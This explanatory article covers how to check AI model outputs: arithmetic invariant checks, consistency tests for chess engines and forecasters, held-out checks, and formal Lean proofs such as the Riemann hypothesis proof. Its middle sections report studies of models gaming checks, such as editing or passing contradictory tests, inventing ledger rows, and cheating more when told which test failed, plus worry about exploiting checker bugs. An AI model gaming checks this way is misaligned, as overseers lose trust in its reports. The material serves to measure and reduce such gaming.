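It would be convenient if the number of violations fell steadily as models improved. Results from six of the eleven models show that it doesn't:

| Model | Accuracy | Calculations read per answer | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag | Wrong answers with a flag from either check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 3.3 | 0.6% | 42% |
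| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 5.3 | 14.3% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 4.7 | 1.9% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 3.3 | 7.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 10.2 | 23.2% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 3.8 | 14.7% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but the arithmetic check flagged 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was about the same as that of gpt-oss-20b, the least accurate model in the test.

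Some of the variation comes from how many calculations a model writes out. Qwen3-235B-2507 printed about three times as many readable calculations as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gave it more chances to make an error. But GLM-5.3-Flash printed nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 5 and had far fewer flags. On a subset of the problems, reasoning before answering also cut the flagged share of GPT-5.4's correct answers from 11.7% to 2.7%.

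An arithmetic check raises no alarms on a model that prints only its final answer. If alarms increase after an upgrade, the operator should find out whether the new model is making more errors or just showing more of its working.

The last column comes closer to measuring how visible the errors are, although it includes the judge model's flags. The two checks flagged a step in 85–92% of wrong answers from the four least accurate of the eleven models, and in 33–77% of those from the five most accurate. Those five models gave only 12 to 61 wrong answers each, so their individual percentages are rough, but they suggest that a better model's errors are harder to detect.

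### Passing the check without doing the task

Training a model to pass a check can make the check useless even while errors remain common. Suppose a developer rewards a model for returning a ledger with the right number of rows. The model may learn to keep every row, or it may learn to add an invented row whenever it drops a real one. Violations disappear in both cases, so the operator can't tell from the row count which the model has learned.

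Retrying until an output passes has a similar effect without any training, because it favours errors that the check can't detect. Steering can do the same, as with the molecular model whose valid poses were in the wrong place about a third of the time.

Most measurements of this behaviour come from programming, where the check is a set of tests that the code must pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests to contradict the written instructions and told the models to put the instructions first. A model that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so any model that passes has satisfied them without doing the task.

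On tasks taken from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 about 50%, and o3 49%. The models cheated less on short programming puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong expected value.

The rates come from tasks that models had no legitimate way to pass, so they don't estimate how often models cheat on tasks they can do. They also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests.

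When the models could see which tests had failed and submit again, their average pass rate on the normal software tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%. A monitor that tells a model which check it failed before asking for another try may also increase cheating.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, makes models more likely to game checks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, gamed the checks substantially more often on identical tasks. The comparison is well controlled but covers only one pair of models.

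Task difficulty also seems to matter. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), eight models tried twenty coding tasks three times each. Models appeared to try to game the score on all but two tasks, and more models tended to do so on harder tasks. Some of these cases were false alarms. On one task, for example, the models looked through a program's build settings, which they needed to do to repair the build.

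Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. According to *Coding or Cheating?*, problems that users had reported in earlier Claude models no longer appeared in recent ones. Training can evidently reduce cheating as well as increase it.

Limiting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the models did worse on the normal tasks because they had less to work from. Letting the models read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss. This worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had mainly cheated by editing the tests.

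Letting the models ask for human help also lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Similarly, if a check on a table of action items rejects every row without an owner, the model may invent an owner, so the format should allow "unassigned".

### Consistency tests for models that outperform people

When a model is better than any human expert, nobody can label its outputs as right or wrong with much confidence. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out that people can still recognise when two answers can't both be right. They used metamorphic relations to test Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person.

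The chess engine Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the two players swap positions and colours, the player to move has the same prospects, so the score shouldn't change. A beginner can understand why the two scores should match without knowing who is winning. If they differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by at least d/2.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
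|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected (no pawns) | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players' positions swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. Once Black had played it, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

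More computing power reduced these failures only slowly. When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving a score, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, or about 1.4 to 1.9 for each doubling of positions.

Testers can also search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered chess positions to make the contradictions larger, and it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Testers can use this kind of search before release to compensate for errors becoming rarer, but a live monitor can't, because users choose the inputs.

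A chess engine can still pass the consistency test by making the same mistake about both positions, just as a language model can repeat an error across paraphrases. The test finds some of a superhuman player's mistakes, but the share it finds is unknown.

### Forecasts that have to agree with each other

Forecasting has the same difficulty for a different reason, since nobody knows the right answer until the event. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) derives ten checks from the rules of probability. The simplest tests whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

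They measure a violation by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the score is:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When p and q add up to 1, the score is zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the total by ten percentage points but score about 0.057. A given gap scores higher near 0% or 100%, where a small change in probability changes the betting odds a lot.

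Among the language models tested, those whose forecasts were more consistent also tended to be more accurate when their forecasts were compared with the actual outcomes. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including checks on conditional probabilities, while other checks gave little information about accuracy.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question gives no information about what will happen, but it passes seven of the ten checks. One of the three it fails requires the probability of two events both happening to equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The forecaster answers 50% for each of the last two probabilities, which multiply to 25%, but it also answers 50% for both events happening.

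### Keeping some checks out of training

Making a forecaster consistent may not make it more accurate, even if consistent forecasters are more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program had used, but not on other checks, and they weren't more accurate.

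An engineer can hold out some of the checks to find out whether a model has learned to do the task or only to pass the checks. The held-out checks are used only for measurement, while the rest can be used in prompts, retries and training. If violations of the checks in use fall but violations of the held-out checks don't, the model has probably learned to pass the checks in use. If both fall, the model has more likely improved at the task.

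The held-out checks should look for the same errors in a different way. For the ledger, a developer might train on the row count and hold out the column total. A model that replaces a lost payment with an invented row will pass the count but fail the total, unless the invented amount equals the missing one.

Held-out checks also become less informative with repeated use. If a team compares twenty versions of a model and always releases the one with the fewest held-out violations, it is selecting for versions that pass those checks too. People still have to read a sample of the outputs from time to time.

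### Outputs that carry their own proof

An invariant check tests a necessary condition, so it can prove an output wrong but not right. A certificate works in the opposite direction. The model supplies extra information c along with its answer y, and a program V examines them both for the input x:

V(x, y, c) accepts ⇒ y is correct for x

If the program accepts the certificate, the answer is right. A rejection doesn't prove the answer wrong, because a right answer can come with a faulty certificate.

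Certificates therefore keep their value as models improve. If V has no faults, every answer it accepts is correct, whether the model is wrong half the time or one time in a million. Training a model to pass the check is also much less of a problem, because the model can pass only by giving a right answer.

Sorting comes close to this without any extra output, because its two checks together cover everything the task requires. For harder tasks, the best-known certificate is a formal proof that a computer can check step by step.

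On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read in a reasonable time, and was written in Lean, the most widely used formal proof language in mathematics.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The statement lists four things that they had confirmed:

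1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The files compile without errors.
3. They prove exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs accept the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results behind it. A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. It proved identical statements, and six checkers accepted it.

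Explaining the proof to people takes longer. Rubinstein's working guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they did not yet have a full explanation of why in ordinary mathematical language.

### Why someone has to read the formal statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

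The statement looks right, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and the mistake would become apparent only when every attempt to prove it failed.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the conditions required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet them. The theorem would then be true because there would be no cases to prove, and Lean would accept a very short proof. This is a vacuous pass, like the hardware assertion about a signal that doesn't exist.

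Formal code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that it had passed Lean could easily assume so.

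Reading the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The community put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Other statements depend on many definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain yet. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Some of these define the 26 exceptional cases known as sporadic groups, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

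The checking program can be wrong too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs that people found in Lean's checkers that year, as AI models became good at finding them. Some users worried that a model under pressure to produce a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

Lean's developers encouraged other programmers to write more independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche and a second verified checker on the Riemann proof. They ran both on an exported copy that contained no executable code, so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

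Checking a certificate of this size takes far more computing than running an invariant check. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein's last check took five hours even for the short version of the Riemann proof.
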